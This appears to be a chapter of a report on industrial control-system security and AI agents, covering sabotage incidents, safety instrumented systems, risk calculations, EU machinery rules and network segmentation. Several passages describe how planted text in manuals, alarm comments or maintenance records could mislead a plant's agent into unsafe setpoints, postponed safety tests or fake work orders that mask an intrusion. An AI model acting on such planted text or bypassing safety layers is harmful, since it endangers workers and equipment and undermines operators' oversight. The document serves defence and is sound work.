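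A bad batch in a factory can be harder to notice than a thawed freezer in a shop, because it can look normal. If a syrup recipe relies on heat to kill bacteria and the tank runs for an hour at 10 degrees below the 70 shown on the screen, the syrup will still pour and taste as it should. The plant will learn of the problem from a laboratory test, if it tests that batch, or from customer complaints.

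### Damaged equipment

In the May 2026 attack on the Israeli food producer, the intruder treated the plant's two refrigeration systems differently. Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant* bases its account on Profero, the security company that handled the response. On the older system, the intruder changed only settings (the setpoints, protection thresholds and alarm limits), which engineers corrected the same night. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) reports that the changes would have ruined the food if staff had not noticed them.

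On the newer system, the intruder also erased the controller's configuration, took valves out of automatic control and held them open, so the controller could no longer correct their positions. Three compressors failed, and the system vented its carbon dioxide. The people who knew how to save the machinery could not log in because the intruder had also changed the password on the central controller.

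The repair took far longer than undoing the settings. Engineers had to trace each wire in the electrical panel against the drawings and define it again in the controller. According to Kaspersky ICS CERT, they could not get identical compressors, so they reworked the system around different ones and refilled it with gas. A good backup of the controller's configuration would presumably have avoided most of the tracing, but the compressors would still have needed replacing.

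Like the managers in Poland, the engineers called to the plant expected an ordinary breakdown. They had heard that the cold rooms were getting warmer. The intruder had changed the alarm limits as well as the setpoints, so the alarms were no longer reliable and the room temperature was the best evidence left.

An older case shows that attackers can wreck equipment without controlling it so precisely. In 2014 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security reported that intruders had used targeted emails to get into a steelworks' office network, and from there into the plant. Control components then failed repeatedly, until the operators could not shut down a blast furnace in a controlled way, and the plant suffered massive damage. The agency said the intruders knew industrial control and steel production in detail. Its account is only a few paragraphs long and does not name the steelworks,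 so outsiders cannot tell whether the intruders meant to wreck the furnace or did so by accident.

The steelworks is also an example of why stopping a machine is not always safe. When the cameras at GE Appliances halt an assembly line, the half-built ovens can sit there without harm. But metal in a stopped furnace cools and sets, a reactor may need its coolant pump to keep running, and warm syrup thickens in the pipes. An agent that can only stop machines can therefore still destroy equipment, so a plant has to work out for each machine what a sudden stop would do.

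### Injury and release

Commands injure people mainly through energy that the process already holds, such as heat, pressure, height or motion. If the tank of cleaning solution overflows, the hot liquid scalds anyone standing beside it, and any that reaches an open drain is also an environmental release. When nobody is in the room, the same command causes only the release, so injuries are hard to predict from the command alone. Maintenance is especially dangerous because people put their hands into machines that they believe will stay still.

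Neither CERT Polska nor Cooling Post reports an injury. In Israel, this may be partly because the relief valves released the carbon dioxide outdoors. In a closed machine room, it could have suffocated the engineers who came to investigate the warm freezers. In France, the authorities linked at least 15 fires to the October attack, according to Playtech.ro, although the attackers apparently meant only to spoil food.

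Attackers can also aim to cause a release. In 2025, hacktivists, people who attack computers to make a political point, opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam through controls that the operator had left exposed to the internet. *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) includes the case in its yearly tally and describes it as a low-technology attack that lasted for hours.

Severe injuries usually happen only when protective equipment fails at the same time as the controls. This is why the Triton malware, which targeted a safety system, alarmed engineers more than attacks that only stopped a plant.

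### Counting the attacks

Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells one-way gateways, counted 57 attacks with physical effects in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. Ginter and colleagues compile the count for the company together with ICS STRIVE, a public collection of industrial incidents. They publish the full list, so anyone can check it.

An incident counts only if it was deliberate, had a physical effect such as lost production, damage or injury, and hit manufacturing, transport, building automation, heavy industry or critical infrastructure. It must also be public, and the researchers must be confident that it happened as described. An attack that touched only office computers still counts if production suffered, as it does when a factory can't ship goods without its ordering system. The total therefore covers much more than sabotage of machinery, including the month-long shutdown at Jaguar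 Land Rover and a container ship that ran aground because of satellite-navigation jamming.

In earlier years, only about 30 percent of the cases involved direct interference with control equipment. Another 30 percent were precautionary shutdowns, 30 percent happened because production depended on office systems, and the rest came through suppliers or customers. Nobody can update that breakdown for 2025, because 65 percent of the public accounts don't explain how the attack affected operations. If the old proportions still hold, intruders interfered directly with control equipment in fewer than 20 of the 57 incidents.

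The fall from 76 to 57 incidents is also less encouraging than it looks. The independent analyst Dale Peterson (2026), in *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, attributes it largely to a drop in ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's computers and demand payment. Ransomware incidents fell from 45 to 23, while attacks by hacktivists rose from 1 to 11. Peterson warns against reading much into percentages of such small numbers and considers the overall picture largely unchanged since 2022. For a manufacturer, the shift matters more than the total because ransomware gangs stop production to get paid, whereas hacktivists intend to cause physical effects.

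The true number is certainly higher, because companies keep many incidents private and some never learn that they had one. Ginter and colleagues also left out the Polish attack, which they classed as a near miss because heat and power kept flowing. When they compiled their figures, CERT Polska had not yet published its findings about the smaller heating plant. A stopped turbine seems to meet their conditions, so the count for 2025 should probably be 58.

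Next year's figure will depend on what the tally counts. The attacks on refrigeration in October and November 2026 hit many hundreds of sites, but the tally excludes retail and counts incidents rather than sites. Seven hundred spoiled cold stores could count as one incident, because of the abattoir and the food processors, or perhaps not count at all.

### Harm from a plant's own agent

None of the investigators of these incidents blames an AI agent that the plant had installed. The attackers in Poland and Israel used stolen or default logins and their own knowledge. The AI in Monterrey belonged to the intruder and got no further than a login page. Kaspersky ICS CERT calls this the first documented attempt by AI to reach a plant's controls. The closest examples of harm through a plant's own agent, veganmosfet's pump and the timber in the Swedish kiln experiment, were simulated.

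This is weak evidence that such agents are safe. Few of them could change a machine setting by late 2026, so there have been few opportunities for an accident. Ginter and colleagues would also leave an accident out of their tally of attacks, because they exclude errors and equipment failures. If an agent misread an old work order and overfilled a tank, they would not count the incident, however much damage it did.

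Such an accident could also pass for an ordinary fault. Staff at the heating plant in Poland mistook a deliberate attack for a contractor's error, even though somebody had locked the plant's controllers with a password. A bearing failure caused by an agent relying on a false date would leave much less evidence, so the technician would see only a worn bearing in an old pump, replace it, and close the work order.

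## Interlocks and safety systems that act when the controls are wrong

Factories needed protection against wrong commands long before AI agents, because sensors drift, valves stick and operators press the wrong button. Engineers surround a dangerous process with several safeguards, each there in case the others fail. Most of them work the same way whether a bad command comes from a tired operator, an intruder or a misled agent, but they protect much less well when one agent can affect several of them.

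### Four layers of protection

A steriliser that heats cans of food with pressurised steam could burst if the pressure rose too far, so it might have four layers of protection. The first is ordinary control, in which a PLC reads the pressure and closes the steam valve as the pressure rises. If it keeps rising, an alarm sounds and an operator shuts off the steam by hand. The third layer is a safety instrumented system with its own pressure sensor, logic and steam valve. It closes that valve at a fixed pressure, called the trip limit, without waiting for anyone. The last layer is a relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the pressure is high enough to push it open. The relief valve has no software, so nobody can change its setting over a network.

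Interlocks can be built in hardware or software. A switch on the steriliser's door may cut the power that holds the steam valve open, so no steam enters while the door is open. A few lines of logic in the PLC can do the same job more cheaply, but then anyone who can alter the PLC may be able to disable both the control and the interlock.

Interlocks and safety systems exist to prevent injuries and explosions, and they do little to protect the product. If an agent lowers a steriliser's temperature by five degrees, the pressure falls and none of them acts.

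### How often a layer fails

Engineers rate a protective layer by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't act when needed. A layer with a probability of 0.01 fails about once in 100 demands, so it cuts the number of accidents by a factor of 100.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). IEC 61511 applies the same levels to the process industries.

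| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Cuts accidents by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The level applies to the whole chain of sensor, logic and valve. If the valve sticks one time in 20, the chain fails at least one time in 20, however good the safety controller is. The bands above are for functions that have to act no more than about once a year. For functions that act more often, such as the guard on a press that a worker opens every few minutes, the standards limit the number of dangerous failures per hour.

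### One agent behind two layers

Engineers commonly use layer-of-protection analysis to decide whether a process has enough safeguards. They estimate how often something goes wrong, multiply that frequency by the probability that each layer fails to stop it, and compare the result with a target.

Suppose the regulator on the factory's steam main sticks open once in ten years and sends too much pressure to the steriliser. The PLC fails to cope one time in ten, the operator fails one time in ten, and the safety system fails one time in 100. Leaving out the relief valve for now, the expected number of accidents is

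$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.00001 \text{ a year}$$

or one in 100,000 years. Now give an agent a login that can change both setpoints and alarm limits. If the agent can defeat the first two layers, their probabilities of failure rise to 1. If it also causes the excess pressure once a year, the first number rises to 1 as well.

| | Events a year | Control fails | Operator fails | Safety system fails | Accidents a year |
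|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers fail independently | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Agent defeats control and alarms | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Agent also causes the event | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The safety system is equally reliable in the top and bottom rows. Accidents are 1,000 times as frequent in the bottom row because the safety system is the only layer left and has to act once a year instead of once every 1,000 years.

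An agent can do a lot of harm even if it only occasionally defeats both layers. Suppose it defeats both in one event out of 20, and in the rest the layers fail independently, with a 0.01 chance that both fail. The overall chance that both fail is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.06 instead of 0.01, which makes accidents about six times as frequent.

A relief valve that fails one time in 100 would make every figure in the last column 100 times smaller, including the worst. This is a strong reason to keep at least one layer of protection that no software can reach.

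### Adding attacks to the calculation

The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't make the failure of another more likely. The agent's shared login means the first two layers aren't independent. The calculation also assumes that failures are random, which isn't true of a deliberate attack. The safety system's 0.01 probability of failure accounts for faults such as seized valves and dead sensors, but an intruder who controls the system's logic can make it fail every time. Intruders can also wait until a safety function is out of service, and try again if the first attempt fails.

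In *Cyber LOPA*, Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020) tried to repair the method by including attacks. They point out that plants keep the safety system's sensors, logic and valves separate from the control system's, but often connect the two systems with a data link to exchange readings. An intruder who takes over the control system may reach the safety system through that link.

Their example is a chemical reactor that could overflow. They simulated the reactor at Qatar University and connected the simulation to a real control system. The target is at most one overflow in a million years. By the ordinary method, the existing safeguards allow 113 in that time, so a new safety system has to cut the rate by a factor of 113. Control system breakdowns account for most of these overflows, because they start the problem and remove the first layer of protection at the same time.

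Let *a* be the chance that a direct attack disables the safety system, and *b* the chance that an intruder in the control system gets through the link. The safety system's own probability of random failure on demand, *P*, then has to satisfy

$$P \le \frac{1 - 148.7a - 7.6b(1-a)}{(1-a)(117 - 7.6b)}$$

If *a* and *b* are both zero, *P* can be as high as 1 in 117. If *a* is 0.3 percent and *b* is 4.26 percent, the limit is about 1 in 500, more than four times as strict as the ordinary method's limit. If *a* is above about 0.67 percent, the top of the fraction is negative, which means security is too poor for any safety system to meet the target, however reliable its parts are.

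The attack probabilities are hard to establish. Tantawy and colleagues based theirs on their own penetration tests and a public database of vulnerabilities, and they concede that researchers dispute how to assign such numbers. Manufacturers have failure records for valves, but there is no agreed record of how often attacks succeed. Small errors also matter, because a change of 0.001 in *a* shifts the required reliability by about 15 percent when attacks are unlikely and by about 80 percent near the limit. The team considers this sensitivity acceptable when attacks are unlikely, if the estimates are accurate to about 0.001.

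No one has nearly that much precision. An attack probability can also rise from nearly zero to nearly one with a new generation of models, as it did on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network.

Other researchers have added attacks to fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to trace how failures combine. Tantawy and colleagues describe one group that gives faults numerical probabilities but rates attacks only as low, medium or high. This avoids false precision, but it means engineers can't calculate the probability of an outcome that requires both a fault and an attack.

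A plant can also use the table without attack probabilities, by crossing out every layer that an intruder or agent could reach through a network and checking whether the remaining layers are enough. For the steriliser, this removes the control and the alarm. If the safety system has a network connection, it is removed too, and only the relief valve remains. The method is pessimistic because it assumes every reachable layer has already failed, but it identifies the processes where a single login could lead to a burst vessel.

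### Weakening protection through maintenance

Technicians need ways to switch safety systems off for regular maintenance. A technician who tests the steriliser's safety sensor will usually bypass it first, so that the test doesn't stop the line. Until somebody removes the bypass, that safety function's probability of failure is 1. Being on bypass for just under four days a year adds about 0.01 to the function's average probability of failure, which doubles the figure in the example.

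Overdue tests are less obvious. A safety valve may sit still for years, so nobody knows it has seized until a test or an emergency. If hidden faults arise at a rate of λ a year and technicians test the valve every *T* years, a fault goes unnoticed for half that interval on average, and the average probability of failure on demand is roughly

$$P \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

With one hidden fault in 50 years (λ = 0.02) and a yearly test, *P* is 0.01. If the test slips to once every four years, *P* rises to about 0.04. The safety system is then about four times as likely to fail when it is needed, even though nobody has sent it a command or changed its program.

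Changing a trip limit can make a safety function ineffective even when its equipment works. The tank of cleaning solution overflows at 3.6 metres, so a cut-off set at 3.7 metres would not act in time. A test may not reveal the change, because technicians check that the system trips at the limit in the records. If somebody has changed the record as well, the test will pass.

An agent that manages maintenance records can cause all of these problems without any connection to the safety controller. It might postpone a test because the valve has never failed, close a work order that should have prompted someone to remove a bypass, or copy a trip limit from the manual for a different model. Software that classifies actions as disruptive or non-disruptive, as Ultimo's does, could easily label a postponed test non-disruptive because the line keeps running.

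The layers of protection are also less independent if one agent schedules the tests for all of them. The control system, the safety system and the relief valve may share no wires, but if the agent wrongly classifies the steriliser as out of use, it may cancel the tests for all three. The relief valve could then rust shut while its inspection is overdue, even though it can't receive network commands.

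### Triton

In 2017 intruders used the Triton malware to attack the safety system at Petro Rabigh, a Saudi refinery. AI played no part. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), they had entered the company's office network by May through a badly configured firewall, then reached a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers.

On 2 June the malware accidentally shut down one safety controller, which halted the refinery. Engineers blamed a mechanical fault and restarted the refinery after a week. Staff in Poland and Israel later also mistook attacks for ordinary breakdowns. The refinery intruders kept their access for another two months. On 4 August six safety controllers shut the refinery down again for ten days, and it lost about $938,000 in revenue. Neither shutdown caused physical damage.

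The intruders probably wanted to do something much worse than shut the refinery down. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* announced an indictment against a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute. In allegations that no court has tested, prosecutors say that the conspirators designed Triton to let the refinery run unsafely while everything appeared normal, and that a fault in their attack triggered the shutdowns instead.

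The safety system's design helped to prevent this. Its redundant processors compared their programs, found that they didn't match, and shut the process down. Luck also helped, because a more careful intruder might have passed the comparison.

Separation could have stopped the attack much earlier. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports, citing Dragos's analysis, that the refinery had connected the safety system to its operations network, against recommended practice. Somebody had also left the controller's key switch in the position that allows program changes. Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, advised customers to isolate the safety network and remove the key when nobody is programming. The key is a useful safeguard against any software, including an agent, because a person has to be in the room to turn it.

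Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* argues that attackers could do the same to any make of safety system, and that simple procedures and control over changes would prevent most of the danger at little cost. But people neglect procedures first, because a lapse such as leaving a key in a switch saves an engineer a walk and causes no trouble for years.

Idaho National Laboratory counts 41 signs of the intrusion that preceded the August shutdown, and judges that staff had a good chance of noticing 14 of them. It compiled the list with hindsight, but the first shutdown was hard to miss. A safety system that trips without an obvious cause has either failed or detected something, and staff should find out which before restarting the plant.

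### Language models and safety decisions

CISA and ASD's ACSC say in their December 2025 guidance that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone, and a language model can give operators plausible but false information. The agencies don't object to automation itself. A safety instrumented system also acts without a human when it trips, but it follows fixed rules that engineers can check.

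Passing tests isn't enough to earn a model a safety rating, however good the model is. An agent could run 300 tests in an afternoon, and passing them all would be decent evidence that it fails less than one time in 100, because a system with that failure rate has only about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row. But the result applies only to situations like the tests, and an attacker who can write to a maintenance record will choose a different kind of situation. The plant would also have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier updated the model.

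A plant that follows the guidance still has to decide what counts as a safety decision. Closing the steriliser's emergency valve clearly counts. Postponing that valve's test also counts, even though it looks like scheduling, because it can raise the chance of an accident fourfold. Approving a bypass and editing a trip limit belong in the same category. An agent can still do useful work, such as listing overdue tests or finding bypasses left in place after their work orders ended, provided that a person responsible for safety makes any changes.

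The agencies also list bypassed safety processes among the main risks of adding AI to OT. They advise operators to include the AI system's failures in their safety procedures. For the steriliser, engineers would add "the agent raises the pressure and silences the alarm" to the list of initiating events, alongside the stuck regulator.

### Legal protection for safety functions

On 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive of 2006 and make some of this separation a legal duty for machine manufacturers. Machines that reached the market under the directive can stay there, so for many years factories will still use equipment built to the older rules.

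Under the regulation, connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazardous situation. This seems to cover an agent's connector. Manufacturers must identify the software and data that safety depends on, protect them against accidental or intentional corruption, and make the machine record any intervention in its software. Where the risks call for it, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither operators nor the machine may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A log of safety software versions and interventions must remain available for five years after each upload.

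Stricter rules require an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A language model whose weights stay fixed after training may or may not fit that description, and manufacturers will probably argue that it doesn't.

The EU's rules for AI safety functions in machines are still incomplete. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the technical requirements from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them. For up to a year and a half, manufacturers may therefore have only the regulation's general safety requirements to follow, although these apply in full.

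Industry groups also wanted more time for the cybersecurity rules. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) argued in January that key requirements were unclear and that the technical standards would not arrive until late in the year. The groups proposed a delay until 11 December 2027, according to CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026). The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed any postponement. The notice for RISE's *Webinar* on the regulation, from autumn 2026, still gives January 2027 as the starting date and lists cybersecurity among the new requirements.

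The regulation applies to machines as manufacturers design and sell them. It protects the trip limit stored in the steriliser's controller, but the work order for testing that limit is in the factory's maintenance system, where an agent may be able to postpone the test.

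## Dividing the network: zones, buffer networks and one-way links

A safety system acts only when a process is already close to danger. Dividing the plant's network, which engineers call segmentation, can stop a bad command before it reaches a controller. This also protects things that safety systems don't cover, such as the quality of the syrup. On an undivided, or flat, network of 60 devices, an intruder who takes over one device can try to connect to the other 59. If the plant splits the network into five groups of 12, the intruder can try only the 11 others in that group, plus any devices that can be reached through links between groups.

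### Zones and conduits

The usual method of dividing a network comes from IEC 62443, an international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. Engineers group assets with similar security needs into zones and connect the zones with controlled communication paths called conduits. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends this model in *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which it published in January 2026 with agencies from six other countries.

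In the syrup factory, the PLCs and operator screens of the syrup line would form one zone, the historian and the manufacturing execution system a second, and the office computers a third. The steriliser's safety system would have its own zone, because it has to work even when the other systems have failed. Contractors' laptops also need a separate zone, because they are connected to other companies' networks much of the time.

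The engineers then list the traffic that each zone needs. They can record most of it from the network, because controllers repeat the same exchanges all day. NIST suggests that plants may need to start with passive monitoring, which sends nothing onto the network. Rare traffic is easier to miss. If a recipe for Christmas syrup crosses the network once a year and the engineers leave it off the list, the new firewall will block it. NIST also notes that a loss of network communication can trigger a fail-safe response, so an incomplete list could stop a line even without an attack.

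Next, the engineers set up conduits for the listed traffic and block everything else:

| From | To | Traffic allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Syrup line | Site operations | Temperatures, vibration readings, alarms |
| Site operations | Syrup line | Recipes and the day's sequence of batches |
| Safety system | Syrup line | Status readings |
| Site operations | Buffer network | A copy of the historian's data |
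| Office | Buffer network | Queries to the copied historian |

No row lets an office computer contact a PLC. NIST likewise recommends that plants following the Purdue model use firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a device at level 4 can't directly reach levels 2, 1 or 0.

Finally, the engineers set a target security level for each zone and conduit, based on the kind of attacker it should withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse. Level 2 covers attackers with simple means and general skills, level 3 covers those with sophisticated means and knowledge of industrial systems, and level 4 covers those who also have extensive resources and strong motivation. If the equipment falls short of the target, the plant adds protection. Unlike safety integrity levels, security levels don't correspond to probabilities, so engineers can't use them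 as factors in a layer-of-protection analysis.

AI makes the distinction between levels 2 and 3 less clear. The intruder in Monterrey showed no sign of industrial knowledge, but Claude recognised the utility's industrial gateway. A factory that chose level 2 because it expected unskilled intruders should probably reconsider.

### What each barrier blocks

A basic firewall allows a connection only if a rule permits its source, destination and type of traffic. It doesn't check the content, so a rule that allows the historian to contact a PLC may let it change values there as well as read them. A firewall with deep packet inspection examines the messages, so it can allow a request to read a temperature but block a request to change one. It has to decrypt encrypted traffic first, which makes it a valuable target, because an intruder who controls it may be able to read or alter everything that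 passes through.

The NCSC recommends that every connection start from inside the plant, so that the firewall has no port open to outsiders. But once an ordinary network connection is open, the firewall lets replies back in. A connector that checks a cloud service for new tasks every ten seconds can therefore receive a command through a connection that a supplier truthfully describes as "outbound only". NIST advises plants to consider making outbound firewall rules as strict as inbound ones.

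An industrial buffer network, or DMZ, sits between the office and plant networks. Connections from either side end at a server there, so none runs directly between the two. An intruder who takes over an office computer can reach the buffer's servers but has to break into one of them before trying the plant. The servers still pass on the data they are meant to transfer, such as software updates and recipe files, so they have to check the contents.

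A jump host is a well-protected computer in the buffer network that people must log in to before they can reach plant equipment. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (April 2026), written with four other US departments and agencies, strongly recommends one. It should be the only entrance for remote access and require both a password and a second proof of identity. A jump host stops a contractor's laptop from connecting directly to a PLC, but it lets through commands from anyone with a valid login, including an agent operating the screen of an engineer who has already logged in.

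Many office programs need only measurements, so a plant can send its readings to a second historian in the buffer network and have those programs query that one. Their queries then can't slow down or alter the original historian. The copy still contains any false readings from a faulty sensor, and an intruder could use it to learn how the process normally behaves. If the second historian fetches the readings instead of the plant sending them, the firewall needs a rule that lets it connect into the plant, and an intruder may be able to use the same rule.

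A one-way gateway, also called a data diode, uses hardware to let data flow in only one direction. In a common design, the plant side has a light transmitter and the outside has only a receiver, so no software setting can make data flow back. Reversing a diode requires installing new equipment, whereas one careless rule can weaken a firewall. Since no reply can return, the sender gets no confirmation that a reading arrived, and the software has to compensate by numbering or repeating messages.

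The NCSC stresses that a diode controls only the direction of data and doesn't check its contents. It also warns against adding a second diode in the opposite direction, with software on the plant side to process incoming data. This arrangement restores the two-way link that the first diode removed, but operators may be tempted to use it when a product expects answers to its requests.

The gateway's position also affects what it protects and what it blocks. In NIST's example, a gateway between levels 2 and 3 may protect the controllers and operator screens from an incident at level 3 or above. In the syrup factory, that gateway would also block the recipes sent down from level 3, so an operator would have to enter them by hand.

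### One maintenance agent in three places

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) describes a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The system needs past sensor readings, maintenance records and enough computing power to process them in near-real time, none of which requires permission to change a setting.

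Suppose the syrup factory buys a similar agent for the circulation pump on its tank. The agent reads vibration and temperature, estimates when the bearing will fail, and recommends a replacement date. The factory could use the same model in any of three places, but an intruder who hijacked it would have very different powers:

| A hijacked agent could | Cloud, standing connection into the plant | Buffer network, copied historian | Outside a one-way gateway |
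|---|---|---|---|
| Read plant data | Live data, and anything else its login reaches | Copied data | Data the plant sends out |
| Command equipment | Yes, if its login allows it | Only through a further break-in or a bad firewall rule | Not through the gateway |
| Look for other devices in the plant | Yes, wherever the connection leads | Buffer servers first | Not through the gateway |
| Give staff false advice | Yes | Yes | Yes |

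In the first placement, the supplier runs the agent in its own cloud, and a connector in the factory keeps a permanent connection open. The agent needs only a few readings, but the supplier may have asked for an engineer's SCADA login because that made installation easier. With that login, an intruder could stop the pump, raise the syrup's setpoint, watch the result and adjust, much as the agents in *PLCBench* did. A read-only login would remove those commands, but the intruder could still use the connection to search for devices with default passwords, unless the conduit leads only to the historian. A break-in at the supplier might also expose every other factory with the same kind of connection.

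In the second placement, the agent runs on a server in the factory's buffer network. The plant pushes new readings to the copied historian every minute, and no firewall rule lets the agent's server connect into the plant. A hijacked agent can misreport the pump's condition. If its login can write to the copied historian, it can also alter the readings that other office programs use. The main danger is that it could reach the plant through the jump host or the update server, which are also in the buffer network and are allowed to connect into the plant. The factory should therefore put the agent in its own small segment and let it contact only the copied historian and the maintenance system.

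In the third placement, a one-way gateway sends the pump's readings out to the agent, which runs in an office or a cloud. Neither the agent nor anyone who has stolen its login can send a message back through the gateway. This protection is much stronger than a read-only login because it doesn't depend on a password or a correct setting. However, it covers only that path. If the same supplier has a remote-repair connection to the pump's controller, an intruder can use that connection instead.

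The one-way gateway makes the agent less useful because the agent can't request more data. If it finds an odd vibration and needs a faster measurement or readings from another sensor, an engineer inside the plant has to change what the gateway sends.

CISA encourages plants to push data out for AI systems to use, "without persistent access into the OT network". The second and third placements fit this advice, but the first doesn't. CISA also says new connections should go through the plant's existing buffer network or jump host, so an AI supplier shouldn't get its own separate route in. The NCSC goes further and recommends that monitoring, analytics and business systems have no direct control over equipment. Under that rule, a maintenance agent could still do its job, because it doesn't need to send commands. Advantech's energy pilot could not operate in its present form, because it adjusts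 heating and lighting through the SCADA system.

### Advice that returns through a person

The last row of the table is the same for all three placements because staff read the agent's advice and act on it. Suppose a hijacked agent outside the gateway reports that the pump's vibration cut-off is set too low and causes needless stops. A planner turns the report into a work order, and a technician takes a laptop to the pump and raises the limit. The intruder has changed a setting in the plant even though the gateway worked as designed.

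Files can travel the same way. If the agent recommends an update for the pump's controller, someone may download it in the office and carry it into the plant on a USB stick. CISA calls removable media a significant route for attackers into isolated networks, because staff rely on it when there is no connection. It recommends checking the files' digital signatures and controlling who may use such devices.

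A false work order can also hide an intrusion. The NCSC describes plants that switch off some security alerts during maintenance to avoid false alarms, and use work management tools to tell the security team when to expect unusual traffic. It advises plants to verify that maintenance is legitimate, because attackers could exploit this system. An agent that can create work orders could schedule fake maintenance for the night an intruder plans to log in. The security team should therefore confirm the job with the person who will carry it out.

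An intruder can still do less through advice than through a live connection. With live access, the intruder can send a command at any hour and correct it a few seconds later. A work order may take days and reach a technician who knows the pump, and an intruder relying on advice can only request work that a technician would plausibly do. But the gateway keeps sending readings out, so a patient intruder can see whether the advice worked and try different advice next month. Nobody appears to have measured how often technicians would reject such orders.

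### Zero trust inside the plant

Boundary devices control traffic between zones but don't stop an intruder from moving around within one, according to NIST's 2023 guide. Zero trust is an approach to security that tries to fix this. It assumes that an intruder is already inside the network, and it checks each request against the requester's identity and circumstances instead of granting access automatically based on network location.

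CISA's April guide explains how to adapt this to OT and describes applying office methods wholesale as neither reasonable nor feasible. Plants can divide zones into smaller segments (microsegmentation) so that a sensor communicates only with its own controller. They can also set read and write permissions for individual data points. For example, the maintenance agent's account could read the pump's vibration but have no access to the syrup's setpoint, even though one PLC stores both.

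Many controllers can't perform these checks. CISA says that most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption, so a PLC typically executes any correctly formed command, whichever device sends it. NIST suggests applying zero trust to more capable equipment, such as the servers at level 3 and above and those in the buffer network. For older controllers, a plant can run the checks at a jump host or gateway in front of them, but the controllers will still accept commands from an intruder who gets behind it.

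The extra checks can also cause harm. If a login server fails while the steriliser's pressure is rising, an operator can't wait for it to restart. CISA treats emergency access as essential, usually through special accounts whose use triggers close scrutiny. It generally prefers digital signatures to full encryption for messages between machines. Signatures show that nobody has altered a message, and if a certificate expires, machines can still read the unencrypted messages and keep working.

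Zero trust helps most against a stolen login used from the wrong computer or at the wrong time. It helps much less against a misled agent, because the request comes from the right account on the right server. Narrow permissions still limit the damage, since the maintenance agent can't change a setpoint its account can't reach. The revision NIST opened in January 2026 proposes new or expanded guidance on zero trust, AI and cloud services.

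### Scott Reynolds on embedded AI

Scott Reynolds is a past president of the International Society of Automation (ISA), which develops the 62443 standards with the IEC. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, he argues that plants following these standards "should have little risk from embedded AI" (AI built into control-system products). He reasons that zones and conduits allow only communication the plant has explicitly approved, so the network blocks any unapproved connection between an AI component and anything outside its zone.

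A network boundary that blocks every connection not explicitly allowed also restricts AI that nobody planned for. Suppose an update adds an assistant to the factory's operator-screen software, and the assistant tries to contact the supplier's cloud. The connection fails because no rule allows it, even if no one at the factory knows the assistant exists. The same default blocks connections from an agent that an engineer has installed on a plant computer without permission.

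Connections that the factory has approved are harder to secure. Suppose the factory creates a conduit so that a process-tuning agent can write the syrup's temperature setpoint, and planted text misleads the agent into sending 90 °C instead of 70 °C. The source, destination, login and type of message all match the conduit's rule. Deep packet inspection can separate reads from writes, but both temperatures arrive as writes. To block the 90 °C command, the factory needs a limit on the setpoint's value, which dividing the network more finely won't provide.

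Skilled intruders look for approved connections. CISA warns that attackers in OT can imitate normal operations by using tools and protocols that the plant already uses. The gateway in Booz Allen's tests, for example, had live sessions with 14 devices, so an intruder who controlled it would not have needed to open a new connection to any of them.

If an agent is built into the SCADA software and shares a zone with the PLCs it commands, it can send them a bad setpoint without using a conduit between zones. Text that misleads the agent could arrive in a manual that an engineer imports or in an operator's comment on an alarm.

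Reynolds could fairly reply that IEC 62443 covers much more than zones, including limits on what each user and program may do, so a factory that lets an agent write any setpoint isn't really following the standards. But then the protection comes from those permissions and from the engineers' judgement in setting them. Reynolds's claim is convincing for embedded AI that has no approved way out and no power to change equipment. For an agent that a factory has deliberately allowed to write, compliance alone doesn't show that the risk is small.

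In the same article, Mike Carr of the access-security company Xona Systems advises isolating AI tools from direct access to production equipment and requiring a person to approve the changes the tools recommend for critical infrastructure. Lauren Blocker of Rockwell Automation adds that unexpected changes can be a sign of compromise even when they come from authenticated accounts.

### How well plants are divided

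Many plants don't meet Reynolds's condition. According to *Launched* (2026), Dragos' summary of its annual report on OT security, 81 percent of assessments found poor segmentation between IT and OT. In 56 percent of penetration tests, the testers misused legitimate tools already on the network without setting off an alert. The summary doesn't give the number of assessments or define "poor", and Dragos sells OT security products and services. Its clients also aren't a random sample, since some may have called Dragos because they had a problem and others may be more interested in security than the average factory.

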